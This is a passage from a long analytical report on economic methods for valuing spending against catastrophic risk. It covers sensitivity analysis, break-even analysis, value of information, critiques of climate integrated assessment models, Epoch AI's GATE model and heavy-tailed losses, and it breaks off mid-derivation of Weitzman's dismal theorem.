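A simulation shows how widely the results vary but not which input is responsible. Variance-based measures, often called Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate the share of the variance that an input X explains alone, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. The total index also includes every interaction that involves X. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when the analyst fixes all the other inputs and varies only X.

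A small example shows why both are needed. Suppose that the risk is either 0.2% or 1%, that a year's GDP removes either 50% or 80% of the removable part, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Jones's published formula gives these best amounts:

| | Removes 50% | Removes 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.2% | 0% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Risk of 1% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Average | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

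Better technology raises spending when the risk is low, because it makes spending worthwhile, and lowers spending when the risk is high, because less money is enough. The two effects almost cancel in the bottom row, so the first-order index of effectiveness is practically zero. Its total index is 7.5%, all from the interaction with risk. Risk alone explains the other 92.5%. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly conclude that effectiveness makes no difference.

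The standard way of estimating both indices takes N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs and a sample of size N, so five inputs and a sample of 10,000 require 70,000 runs. That many runs is practical for a model as simple as Jones's, but may not be for one that takes hours to run. The results also depend on the distributions the analyst chose, and when inputs are correlated, the variance no longer divides cleanly among them.

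### Why the average of the best answers isn't the best answer

Gilson reports that optimal spending in Jones's simulations is slightly more than 8% of GDP. That figure, 8.1%, is the average of 10 million optima, each calculated for a world in which the risk and everything else are known. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain that in climate models run this way, the policymaker in each run is certain about the conditions, even though the modeler is uncertain which run is right. Averaging the runs therefore gives the average decision of policymakers who know the truth, whereas a real government has to choose one level of spending before knowing it.

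Suppose that the risk is either 0% or 2%, with equal odds. The optima are 0% and 23.2% of GDP, and their average is 11.6%. A planner who has to choose first maximizes expected well-being:

u(1 − x) + (1 − E[δ₀] × h(x)) × βV

Here h(x) is the fraction of the original risk that remains after spending x. The uncertain δ₀ only multiplies that fraction, so the formula is linear in the risk and depends only on its average, E[δ₀]. That average is 1%, so the best choice is to spend 15.8%, the same as if the planner knew that the risk was 1%. Spending 11.6% is therefore a mistake in this model, though it still achieves about 94% of the possible gain.

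Averaging the optimal spending levels can also overstate how much to spend. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 0.4%, the optima are 0% and 5.9%, which average about 3%. But the mean risk is 0.2%, which is below the threshold, so the planner should spend nothing.

The same shortcut works for the value of life and for φ, since both also enter as multipliers. (If these inputs are correlated with the risk, the planner needs the mean of their product, not the product of their means.)

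Using the mean fails for ξ because ξ enters through a power. Suppose that spending a year's GDP would remove either 20% or 80% of the removable risk, with equal odds. The mean is 50%, which would suggest spending 15.8% of GDP. At that level, most of the removable risk is already gone in the 80% case, and in the 20% case an extra dollar never does much. The last dollar would return only about 61 cents on average. The best choice is 11.6%, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence and is higher than 9.9%, the average of the optima for the two cases.

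Solving the planner's problem with all five of Jones's distributions at once gives optimal spending of about 10.6% of GDP, well below the baseline of 15.8% but above the 8.1% average of the simulated optima. With the units corrected, the first dollar returns only about 50 cents on average, so the planner should spend nothing. The average of the simulated optima would still be positive, because some spending is optimal in about 15% of runs.

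Climate economists have found errors of this kind in a much larger model. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, studied DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They compared averaged Monte Carlo runs with a version of the model in which the decision-maker takes uncertainty about climate damage into account. The averages were wrong in size, and sometimes wrong about whether uncertainty calls for a stricter policy. They were also contradictory, because they implied larger cuts in emissions but less spending on them.

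Monte Carlo methods can still give the right answer if the analyst applies one level of spending to all the draws, calculates expected well-being, and repeats this for other levels to find the best one. Lemoine and Rudik call the result an open-loop policy because it commits the government in advance. A better policy is a rule that sets each year's spending according to what the government has learned by then. Such a rule is much harder to compute because the best choice today depends on the best choices in every situation that might follow. Jones's model can't represent one because it has only one period of spending.

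### Break-even values

All these tools need distributions. Break-even analysis instead solves for the value of the unknown input at which benefits equal costs. The decision-maker then only has to judge whether the true value is higher or lower. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it to agencies that know too little for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would ask how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule.

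Baxter and colleagues give an example in which the method was enough to make a decision. The Department of Homeland Security considered investing in protective clothing for wildland firefighters without knowing how well it would work or how many people would buy it. The investment would break even if the clothing reduced injuries and deaths by about 3.4%, or if it reached 0.18% of the market, or 985 garments. The analysts considered both values to be at the very low end of what was plausible, so the department could proceed without estimating either input precisely.

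The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, which has to lower the risk of catastrophe by only one chance in 65,000, is a similar case. For spending on Jones's scale, the method doesn't settle much. With the units corrected and the other inputs at baseline, any spending requires a risk of at least 2.4% over ten years. The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.38%, so the threshold lies between the two camps even before anyone adjusts for the shorter period. It also moves with the other unknowns:

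| | One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | Removes 50% | Removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 18% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| At most 50% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| All of it | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Each cell gives the lowest ten-year risk at which the first dollar of safety spending is worth its cost. The highest value is 36 times the lowest, and there are no data for choosing among the cells. Baxter and colleagues warn that break-even analysis works best when only one value is missing. Here three are missing, so an argument about the probability of catastrophe becomes one about the effectiveness of safety spending.

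Farber (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Breaking Bad?* that officials who can't estimate a risk may be no better at the simpler question of whether it exceeds a limit, and that a precise threshold can make them too confident. People tend to treat small risks as zero, and an agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident has little reason to expect one. Farber's examples of disasters that agencies failed to anticipate include the use of passenger jets as weapons and the nuclear meltdowns that followed a tsunami.

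Farber also identifies an error that is easy to make with catastrophic risks, which is to ask only whether the true value is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The risk is then very probably below the 2.4% threshold, but its mean is 2.9%. Jones's planner acts on the mean, so some spending is justified.

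An analyst can also work backwards from what governments already spend to the cost per life saved. Chevalier does this for asteroids. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on planetary defense since 2015. Chevalier guesses that this halved the danger, reducing the chance that a strike wipes out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 deaths on average, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million per death prevented. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now.

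The asteroid figure fits two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, as Chevalier considers possible, in which case the official values overstate what AI safety is worth to them. Or governments may spend too little because the public has trouble judging very small probabilities. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right, and it depends on Chevalier's guess that the danger was halved.

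### The value of information

A government can pay for more evidence before it decides. The value of information is how much that evidence is expected to improve the decision. For example, a measure that costs $100 billion might have a 10% chance of lowering the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and a 90% chance of doing nothing. That reduction is worth $646 billion on Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, so the measure's expected benefit is $64.6 billion and it fails the cost-benefit test.

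If research could reveal in advance whether the measure works, the government would buy the measure only if it did. There is a 10% chance of that, and the government would then gain $546 billion, so the research is worth up to $54.6 billion. That is more than half the price of the measure, which isn't worth buying on present evidence.

Real research is less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a positive result raises the chance that the measure works from 10% to about 31%. That is enough to justify buying the measure, but the government will sometimes pay for one that does nothing, and the study's value falls to about $26 billion.

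Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing in this calculation, however much uncertainty it removes. In Jones's published model, finding out whether the risk is 0% or 2% would be worth about 12% of a year's consumption, because the best amount to spend would be either nothing or 23.2% of GDP. With the units corrected, the best amount is zero in both cases, so the information is worth nothing. It would have value if the possibilities were 0% and 10%, because a 10% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP even after the correction. A variance-based index doesn't capture this difference because it measures how much an input changes the result, whether or not it changes the decision.

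The value of waiting for evidence also depends on when the danger arrives. Baxter and colleagues advise agencies to weigh the benefit of further research against its cost and any harm done while they wait. A five-year study of safety measures would take up half of the ten years that Jones allows for mitigation. But some early spending can go ahead during the study, and it may also produce evidence about ξ.

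## False precision in integrated assessment models

Sensitivity analysis and simulation vary the numbers in a model but take its equations as given. Climate economists have argued for more than a decade about how much to trust the results of integrated assessment models (IAMs) when the equations are guesses too. IAMs compare policies by linking a physical or technological process to the economy. The best-known climate IAM is DICE, developed by the Yale economist William Nordhaus.

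### How a model prices a ton of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide does. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, describes the chain behind it. Economic activity drives emissions, which raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. This changes the climate, and the climate affects people and nature. A climate IAM has one or more equations for each link. The modeler runs it once with expected emissions and again with slightly more emissions in one year. The second run has lower consumption in later years, and the social cost of carbon is the discounted sum of those differences per extra ton:

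SCC = D₁ ÷ (1 + R) + D₂ ÷ (1 + R)² + D₃ ÷ (1 + R)³ + …

D is the damage in each year and R is the discount rate. Many economists build R from three parts:

R = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which people discount future well-being simply because it is in the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

How much carbon dioxide raises temperature depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of its concentration. Climate sensitivity is λ₀ ÷ (1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks. With a λ₀ of 1.2°C, climate sensitivity is 3°C when f is 0.6, 4°C when f is 0.7 and 6°C when f is 0.8, so when feedbacks are strong, a small error in f causes a large error in climate sensitivity.

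The link from temperature to the economy is the damage function. In DICE, warming of T degrees leaves this share of output:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

The modeler chooses π₁ and π₂.

### Pindyck's critique

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck thinks these models are close to useless for choosing a policy. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck 2015) compares two well-known results. Nordhaus used a version of DICE in 2011 and got about $11 a ton. The economist Nicholas Stern used a model called PAGE in a 2007 review and recommended emissions cuts that imply more than $200 a ton.

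Pindyck attributes most of this gap to the discount rate. Nordhaus chose inputs that match market data, with δ at 1.5% and η at 2. Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ of about zero and set η at 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's discount rate is 5.5% and Stern's is 2%. If an extra ton did $3 of damage every year forever, starting 30 years from now, the social cost of carbon would be $12 at Nordhaus's rate and $84 at Stern's. Economics can't settle which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much people today owe later generations.

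The choice of model affects the social cost of carbon more than Pindyck allows. He concludes that it hardly matters, because the discount rate almost determines the result. But Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, find the differences between the three models that US officials used "particularly striking". One of them, FUND, consistently gives lower damages than the other two.

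The damage function is a more serious problem, because better agreement about ethics wouldn't fix it. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls these functions "completely made up", with no theory or data behind them. Modelers usually choose the parameters to match the common view that 2°C to 4°C of warming would cost a few percent of GDP. Nordhaus supported his choice with a range of 1–5% for 4°C from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of IAMs.

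*Valuing Potential Climate Impacts* (Diaz and Moore, 2017) likewise describes the usual form as simple but arbitrary, and notes that modelers tend to fit it to a point estimate at 2°C or 3°C. This causes problems when modelers apply it to greater warming. The table compares a DICE-like function, without the π₁ term, with one that uses T³ instead of T². Both give a 2% loss at 3°C.

| Warming | Loss of GDP with T² | Loss of GDP with T³ |
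|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3°C | 2% | 2% |
| 5°C | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| 7°C | 10% | 21% |

Data from small changes in temperature could hardly distinguish the two functions, yet they differ by 11 percentage points at 7°C. When Pindyck wrote, the studies that the IPCC had reviewed implied roughly a 5% chance that climate sensitivity was above 7°C. (The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C, so this part of the uncertainty has shrunk.)

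Both functions also assume that warming lowers the level of output in a given year. Pindyck cites evidence from 136 countries that higher temperatures reduce the growth rate instead. If warming cut growth from 2% to 1.8% a year, output would be 9% lower after 50 years than without warming, and 18% lower after 100. No choice of π₁ and π₂ in the original equation would represent this effect properly.

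Pindyck also objects that IAMs provide no information about catastrophe. He argues that unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely outcomes do too little damage to justify strict policies. The case for such policies therefore depends on unlikely but enormous losses. A damage function fitted to mild warming can't show how large or how likely those losses are.

Pindyck's last complaint, about honesty, is that a large computer model gives its author's opinions a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" because few readers can check dozens of interacting equations. He compares this with the computer models of the early 1970s that forecast economic collapse as resources ran out. Those models left out the effect of rising prices, which reduce consumption and encourage substitutes, but many people trusted them because they ran on a computer.

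Pindyck regards cutting emissions now as insurance against catastrophe. He sees a case for starting with a carbon tax of $21 or $33 a ton, the official US estimates of the social cost of carbon at the time, which governments could adjust later.

### Why more simulations don't help

Modelers can use Monte Carlo simulation to allow for uncertain parameters, but Pindyck argues that nobody knows the right distributions and that seemingly similar ones can give very different answers. In *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, Pindyck (2012) adjusted three plausible distributions for warming to have the same mean and variance. The amount that people would pay to avoid the warming still differed greatly depending on the distribution.

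Two warming forecasts with the same mean and variance can imply different expected losses. Suppose that in the first, warming is equally likely to be 1.5°C or 4.5°C, and in the second, it has a 90% chance of being 2.5°C and a 10% chance of being 7.5°C. Both have a mean of 3°C and a variance of 2.25. If the loss is 2% of GDP at 3°C and is proportional to the square of warming, the expected loss is 2.5% in both forecasts. If it is proportional to the cube, the expected loss is 3.5% in the first and 4.2% in the second. The gap widens if a dollar matters more to people who have already lost a lot.

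The example also shows that choosing between a square and a cube in the function matters as much as choosing the distribution. Running the simulation more times won't reveal a mistake in either choice. Pindyck writes that we learn "nothing" by putting arbitrary distributions into an arbitrary function.

Simulations with integrated assessment models can help researchers understand the models themselves. The official US simulations showed that the results depend heavily on the discount rate and climate sensitivity, and that the mean is above the median. Researchers can use these findings to decide what to study next. Pindyck's objection that the models give false precision is overstated for this purpose, but it is much more convincing against using the average of the runs as an estimate of the real social cost of carbon.

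Pindyck had used distributions of this kind himself in *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012). He fitted them to warming and its economic effects, and found that people would generally give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming. He later wrote that this work probably understated the uncertainty. In a summary quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he recommended a simple sensitivity analysis of the main parameters as more informative and transparent than Monte Carlo simulation. This analysis rests on no better knowledge of the equations, but it makes the modeler's choices easier to see.

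### What the defenders say

Metcalf and Stock accept that disputes over damage functions, catastrophes and discounting won't be settled before governments have to act. They argue that policymakers still need a number for the cost of carbon emissions, because leaving emissions out of a cost-benefit analysis treats that cost as zero.

In 2006 the US agency that sets fuel economy standards gave no value to lower carbon emissions from light trucks because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14, based on worldwide damage, and zero, its low estimate for damage to the United States alone. Averaging the two hid the disagreement about whose losses to count. Later that year the agency recommended separate figures of $2 for damage to the United States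 and $33 for damage to the world, which was more informative.

Metcalf and Stock also propose criteria for an official estimate. Officials should use the best science, state the uncertainty in numbers, and follow a method that others can understand and repeat. Outside experts should review the estimate regularly, and it should withstand lawsuits and political pressure and help researchers see what to study next. They think an IAM-based process meets these criteria better than the expert panel Pindyck recommends. They argue partly that experts who couldn't use IAMs would have to ignore relevant science, but Pindyck's 2015 proposal explicitly lets experts draw on IAMs. Their worry about politics is harder to answer, because governments often choose panel members to represent a range of views.

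They also point out that ordinary warming, which Pindyck neglects by focusing on catastrophe, is likely to do serious harm to poor countries, and that research on crops, health and storm damage is improving estimates of that harm. This is a good reason to keep estimating ordinary damage, but data on small temperature changes are still little help in estimating the damage from very large ones.

In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, Weyant (2017) attributes much of the uncertainty to gaps in science, which a panel of experts would also face, and not to the way modelers build IAMs. This helps defend the modelers, but a figure like "$42 a ton" is equally misleading whether the missing knowledge is economic or physical. According to Metcalf and Stock, Weyant also wants researchers to report uncertainty better and thinks that IAMs need much more work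 before they can deal credibly with catastrophes.

Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* defends damage functions as simple but transparent, and points out that the models draw on detailed studies of particular industries. It also calls the charge that the models fail to tackle catastrophe "not strictly correct". A modeler can add a catastrophic loss to an IAM, but Pindyck objects that its size and probability would have to come from outside the model.

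*Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming* notes that standard statistical tests don't work for IAMs, so checking forecasts can't settle the argument. The paper instead examines 25 years of revisions to DICE and finds that the largest came from the economic parts of the model, not the environmental ones. This fits Pindyck's view of where knowledge is weakest.

### Official estimates as ranges

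In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and gave a range of $1 to $100 a ton, adding that only order-of-magnitude estimates seemed warranted. An agency couldn't easily use such a range to choose between two fuel economy standards. A government working group therefore ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with five economic scenarios and 10,000 values of climate sensitivity, which made 150,000 runs for each discount rate. Metcalf and Stock report these results for emissions in 2020, in 2007 dollars:

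| Discount rate and statistic | 2010 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, mean | $7 | $12 |
| 3%, mean | $26 | $42 |
| 2.5%, mean | $42 | $62 |
| 3%, 95th percentile | $80 | $123 |

The central estimate, at a 3% discount rate, rose by more than 60% in six years but stayed well within the range of the 2010 figures. The table also shows separately how much the estimates depend on the discount rate, which is partly an ethical choice, and how much on bad luck with the climate. Averaging over discount rates would have hidden this. However, the group gave every model and scenario equal weight, so its 95th percentile describes only the spread of its own runs. The chance that the true cost is higher could be more than 5%.

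Later estimates were higher but no more certain. In 2022, Rennert and colleagues estimated the social cost of carbon in *Nature* at $185 a ton, with a 90% range from $44 to $413. The EPA's 2023 estimates were $120, $190 and $340 a ton at discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%.

Politics has changed the official US estimate of the social cost of carbon at least as much as science has. The first Trump administration used versions of the same kind of model to cut the estimate for 2030 to $8 a ton. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency working group and withdrew its estimates. A warning about false precision can thus lead to opposite reforms, since an agency can either report a wider range or drop the number and treat the benefit as zero.

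### Problems that better inputs can't solve

Stern, whose 2007 review relied on an IAM, later criticized the method. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021) argue in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* that searching for a best policy is a poor way to approach deep uncertainty. To maximize expected well-being, a planner needs a list of outcomes and their probabilities, and nobody can write that list for the climate. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with some heavy-tailed losses, the expected value may not exist.

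They separate this problem from others that research could reduce. Economists have made progress on damage functions and the distribution of losses, but more is needed. Features of the economy such as rapid technological change and badly working markets would be extremely difficult to fit into an IAM, and a model that included them would look very different from present ones.

Stern and colleagues also point out that the results are sensitive to assumptions about damage and technology. In a standard version of DICE, the best policy allows more than 3°C of warming by 2100, but other plausible assumptions support limits close to the internationally agreed target of well below 2°C. Stern and colleagues prefer a "guardrail" approach, in which governments set a limit that avoids the most extreme damage and then check that they can stay within it at an acceptable cost.

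Setting a guardrail requires judging where the danger begins and which costs are acceptable, but it doesn't require an exact damage function. Nordhaus doubts that the world can meet the stricter temperature targets, while Stern and colleagues think it can do so at moderate cost. The approach is useful only if people can make these judgments better than they can estimate damage at 7°C.

### Pindyck's simpler calculation

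Pindyck suggests treating climate catastrophe the way analysts treated the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No data or model could reliably estimate the probability of such a war, but analysts considered plausible scenarios and their effects, which helped governments judge the benefits of arms control.

Experts would first agree on a few possible catastrophes and rough probabilities. In Pindyck's example, GDP 50 years from now has a 20% chance of being 10% lower than it would otherwise be, a 10% chance of being 30% lower and a 5% chance of being 50% lower. In the remaining 65% of cases there is no catastrophe. The expected loss is:

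0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 2% + 3% + 2.5% = 7.5% of GDP

Each catastrophe contributes a similar amount, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Discounting the 7.5% over 50 years gives 4.6% at a 1% rate, 1.7% at 3% and 0.65% at 5%.

These values cover a loss in year 50 only, whereas a catastrophe could reduce output for much longer. The next step is to divide the benefit of avoiding the catastrophes by the total cut in emissions needed to avoid them, which gives a rough social cost of carbon. Suppose that the loss is permanent, world GDP stays at $100 trillion, and avoiding the catastrophes requires cutting emissions by 20 billion tons a year for 50 years, or a trillion tons in all:

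| Discount rate | Loss in year 50 only, valued today | Permanent loss, valued today | Benefit per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% of GDP | 461% of a year's GDP | $461 |
| 3% | 1.7% of GDP | 59% of a year's GDP | $59 |
| 5% | 0.65% of GDP | 14% of a year's GDP | $14 |

The simpler method produces an even wider gap than the one between Nordhaus and Stern, again because of the discount rate. Pindyck proposes using several rates and never claimed that the method would settle which is right. Its advantage is that a reader can see everything that matters in a few lines. Someone who thinks the probabilities should be half as high can halve the answer without running a computer model.

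The method gives the average benefit per ton from a huge cut in emissions, but a carbon tax should reflect the harm from one more ton. These can differ greatly if most of the danger lies beyond a threshold. Similarly, the average return on a package of safety measures can differ from the return on the last measure in it.

### GATE, an integrated assessment model for AI

In March 2025, the research institute Epoch AI released an IAM for AI called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). *GATE* (2025) describes three linked parts. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", the number of computer operations multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the economy's tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner divides output between investment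 and consumption to make an average household as well off as possible over all future time.

Like a damage function, the automation function extends far beyond the available data. The share of tasks that AI can perform rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute. At the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, the share starts to rise at about 10^30.6 operations and reaches full automation at 10^36.5. The second figure comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the documentation allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million. Varying this figure doesn't test whether the relationship should be linear.

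Another assumption limits how far AI can raise output while some tasks still need people. A parameter called ρ, which is always negative, measures how badly a shortage of labor on one task holds back the rest. If AI provides unlimited labor for half of all tasks and the workers on the other half stay where they are, the economy's effective labor quadruples with a ρ of −0.5, doubles with a ρ of −1 and rises by only 41% with a ρ of −2. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objects that it keeps ρ constant, although the way people and AI work together will surely change. Golub still values the equations as "a starting point to argue about", much as defenders of climate IAMs value those models.

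Epoch AI reports that automation in GATE raises economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. At the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The documentation describes them as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own view of the future. These caveats largely answer Pindyck's complaint about honesty.

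His complaint about complexity still applies. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model has more than forty parameters, a "clunky" method of finding solutions, and optional parts that can make it especially unstable. According to its documentation, the solver can make errors for some combinations of inputs, so a user of the interactive version may not be able to tell whether a strange curve reflects economics or a failed calculation.

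GATE handles uncertainty in two ways. Users can change the parameters and compare scenarios, which is ordinary sensitivity analysis. They can also make the planner unsure how much of the economy AI will be able to automate. In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% probability that automation will stop at half of all tasks, 30% that it will stop at four fifths and 20% that it will be complete. When automation passes one half, they rule out the lowest limit and revise the other probabilities. (The documentation revises them to 55% and 45%, but the rule in the paper gives 60% and 40%.)

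GATE's planner has to invest before knowing how far automation can go and can change course later, which is an improvement on averaging the best decisions of planners who already know the truth. But automation in the model always reaches the highest limit that the user includes, and the paper requires one of those limits to be full automation. Uncertainty can therefore delay investment, but it can't produce a future in which AI stops at half of all tasks while investors hope for more.

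Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the finding of explosive growth surprisingly robust. The finding holds under changes within the GATE model, but GATE always assumes that full automation is possible, so those changes don't test that assumption.

GATE does not model catastrophes. *On (Not) Feeling the AGI* notes that it omits the possibility that people lose control of AI or all die. Golub lists loss of control, biological hazards and political instability among the externalities of AI development, and says that slowing development may therefore be good for society. In GATE, more AI never lowers anyone's chance of survival, so the model's planner gains nothing by slowing development for safety.

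A modeler could add a fixed yearly risk of extinction by raising the planner's discount rate by the same amount. The planner would then invest somewhat less in the future but would still gain nothing from making AI safer. To calculate how much to spend on safety, the modeler would need an equation for how the risk changes with computing power and safety work. Nobody has data for that equation, so it would be as arbitrary as the damage functions that Pindyck criticizes. GATE puts a value on the growth that AI might bring, so it can help estimate what humanity would lose in a catastrophe, but it can't estimate the probability of one.

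### The critique and small spending models

Pindyck's main objection applies fully to Jones's model, even though the model has only a few equations. The curve that relates spending to extinction risk has no more support from theory or data than a damage function does, and all 10 million of Jones's simulations use that curve.

The dispute over discounting between Nordhaus and Stern matters much less here, because analyses such as Jones's look only a decade or two ahead. Pindyck's complaint that integrated assessment models leave out catastrophe doesn't apply, since these studies are about catastrophe. But as in Pindyck's own method, the analyst chooses the probability of catastrophe, and multiplying a 1% risk by a $10 million value of life provides no evidence that the risk is 1%.

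Small models are also much easier to check. A reader with a calculator can find the unit mismatch in Jones's formula, but the same mistake could go unnoticed for years in a model with forty parameters. Transparency helps only people who look at the model, though, and a headline figure usually reaches many more. The figure "15.8% of GDP" has three significant digits, although none of the inputs describing how well safety spending works is known to even one.

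Shulman and Thornley's calculation comes closest to what Pindyck recommends, but it lacks an equivalent of the cut in emissions. Climate scientists can estimate the warming caused by a trillion tons of carbon dioxide, whereas nobody can say how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces AI risk.

Pindyck expected economists and climate scientists to agree more easily on rough probabilities of catastrophe than on the details of an IAM. Experience with AI gives little support for this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the probabilities given by the concerned group and the skeptics still differed by a factor of about 170 after a long exchange, while Stern's estimate of the social cost of carbon, $200 a ton, is about 18 times Nordhaus's $11.

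## Heavy-tailed losses and the expected cost

An expected loss is an average, and some losses have no finite average. This happens when the probability of a disaster falls so slowly with its size that each tenfold range of sizes adds at least as much to the average as the range below it. Climate economists have argued since 2009 about how this affects cost-benefit analysis. Their results apply only in part to AI, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be an enormous but finite loss.

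### A loss without a stable average

Suppose that every AI disaster of a certain kind costs at least $1 billion, and that the probability of its costing more than x billion dollars is:

P(loss > x) = x^(−0.8)

This is a power law with a tail exponent of 0.8. Half of the disasters cost less than $2.4 billion. About one in 250 costs more than $1 trillion, and one in 10,000 costs more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output.

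A loss ten times as large is only 6.3 times as rare, because 10^0.8 is 6.3. Disasters costing $10–100 billion therefore add about 1.6 times as much to the average as those costing $1–10 billion, and each later tenfold range adds about 1.6 times as much as the one before. The average is finite only if the analyst sets an upper limit, L, in billions of dollars. Counting losses above L as zero gives a mean of 4 × (L^0.2 − 1) billion dollars, and counting each of them as L instead raises the mean by L^0.2 billion dollars.

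| Limit | Mean if larger losses are left out | Mean if larger losses count as the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $12 billion | $16 billion |
| $10 trillion | $21 billion | $28 billion |
| $100 trillion | $36 billion | $46 billion |

Raising the limit from $1 trillion to $100 trillion triples the mean, although only 0.4% of disasters cost more than $1 trillion.

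The limit matters much less when the tail exponent is well above 1. At an exponent of 1.5, the mean is $3.0 billion with no limit and $2.9 billion without the losses above $1 trillion. At exactly 1, every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean grows without bound as the limit rises.

In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) explain that when losses have a tail exponent of k, the average of the loss raised to the power k or higher is infinite. An exponent between 1 and 2 thus allows a finite mean but an infinite variance, as they report for US hurricane damage. They add that real losses must have some upper bound. In practice, an infinite estimate means that the data contain few or no losses near that bound.

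### Samples and exceedance curves

Suppose the true limit in the example is $100 trillion, so the mean is $46 billion. An analyst who collects 100 losses has a 67% chance of finding none above $1 trillion. Such samples average about $12 billion, a quarter of the true mean. If the sample includes one loss of $50 trillion, the average is more than $500 billion, and neither average is a sensible basis for a budget.

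Past records are poor guides for the same reason. Conte and Kelly compare the strength of hurricanes with the damage they do. The most intense hurricane on record, Patricia in 2015, had a central pressure only 1.1% lower than the previous record. Damage varies far more, partly because it depends on how many people live in the storm's path. When Conte and Kelly fitted a normal distribution to hurricane damage, it implied that one storm in 100 would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 storms exceeded that amount.

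An exceedance curve is more informative than a sample average. It shows, for each size of loss, the probability of a larger one. If both axes use logarithmic scales, a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is minus the tail exponent. A reader can see the chance of a loss above $1 trillion and where extrapolation beyond the data begins.

The usual estimate of the tail exponent from n losses above a threshold m is:

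α = n ÷ [ln(x₁ ÷ m) + ln(x₂ ÷ m) + … + ln(xₙ ÷ m)]

For losses of $1, $2, $5 and $20 billion and a threshold of $1 billion, the logarithms add up to 5.3, so α is about 0.75. The standard error is roughly α ÷ √n. With 24 losses and an estimate of 0.8, the 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so we can't tell from the data whether the mean is finite.

The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. Conte and Kelly explain that a low threshold makes the estimate fit ordinary losses better than extreme ones, while a high one leaves too few losses to estimate from. Researchers have little guidance on where to set it. Another common check plots the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold as the threshold rises, but analysts need this check most when it is unreliable, which is when the exponent is 1 or less.

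### The dismal theorem

Someone chose the exponent in the example, but Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that heavy tails arise almost automatically when people have to learn about a risk from limited experience. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future.

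Let consumption today be 1, future consumption be C, and y be the natural logarithm of C. With the standard utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), so a higher η means that extra consumption loses value faster. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now. The amount people should give up today for the certain future unit is then:

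E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηy)]

Here β discounts the future. If y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the result is finite:

E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

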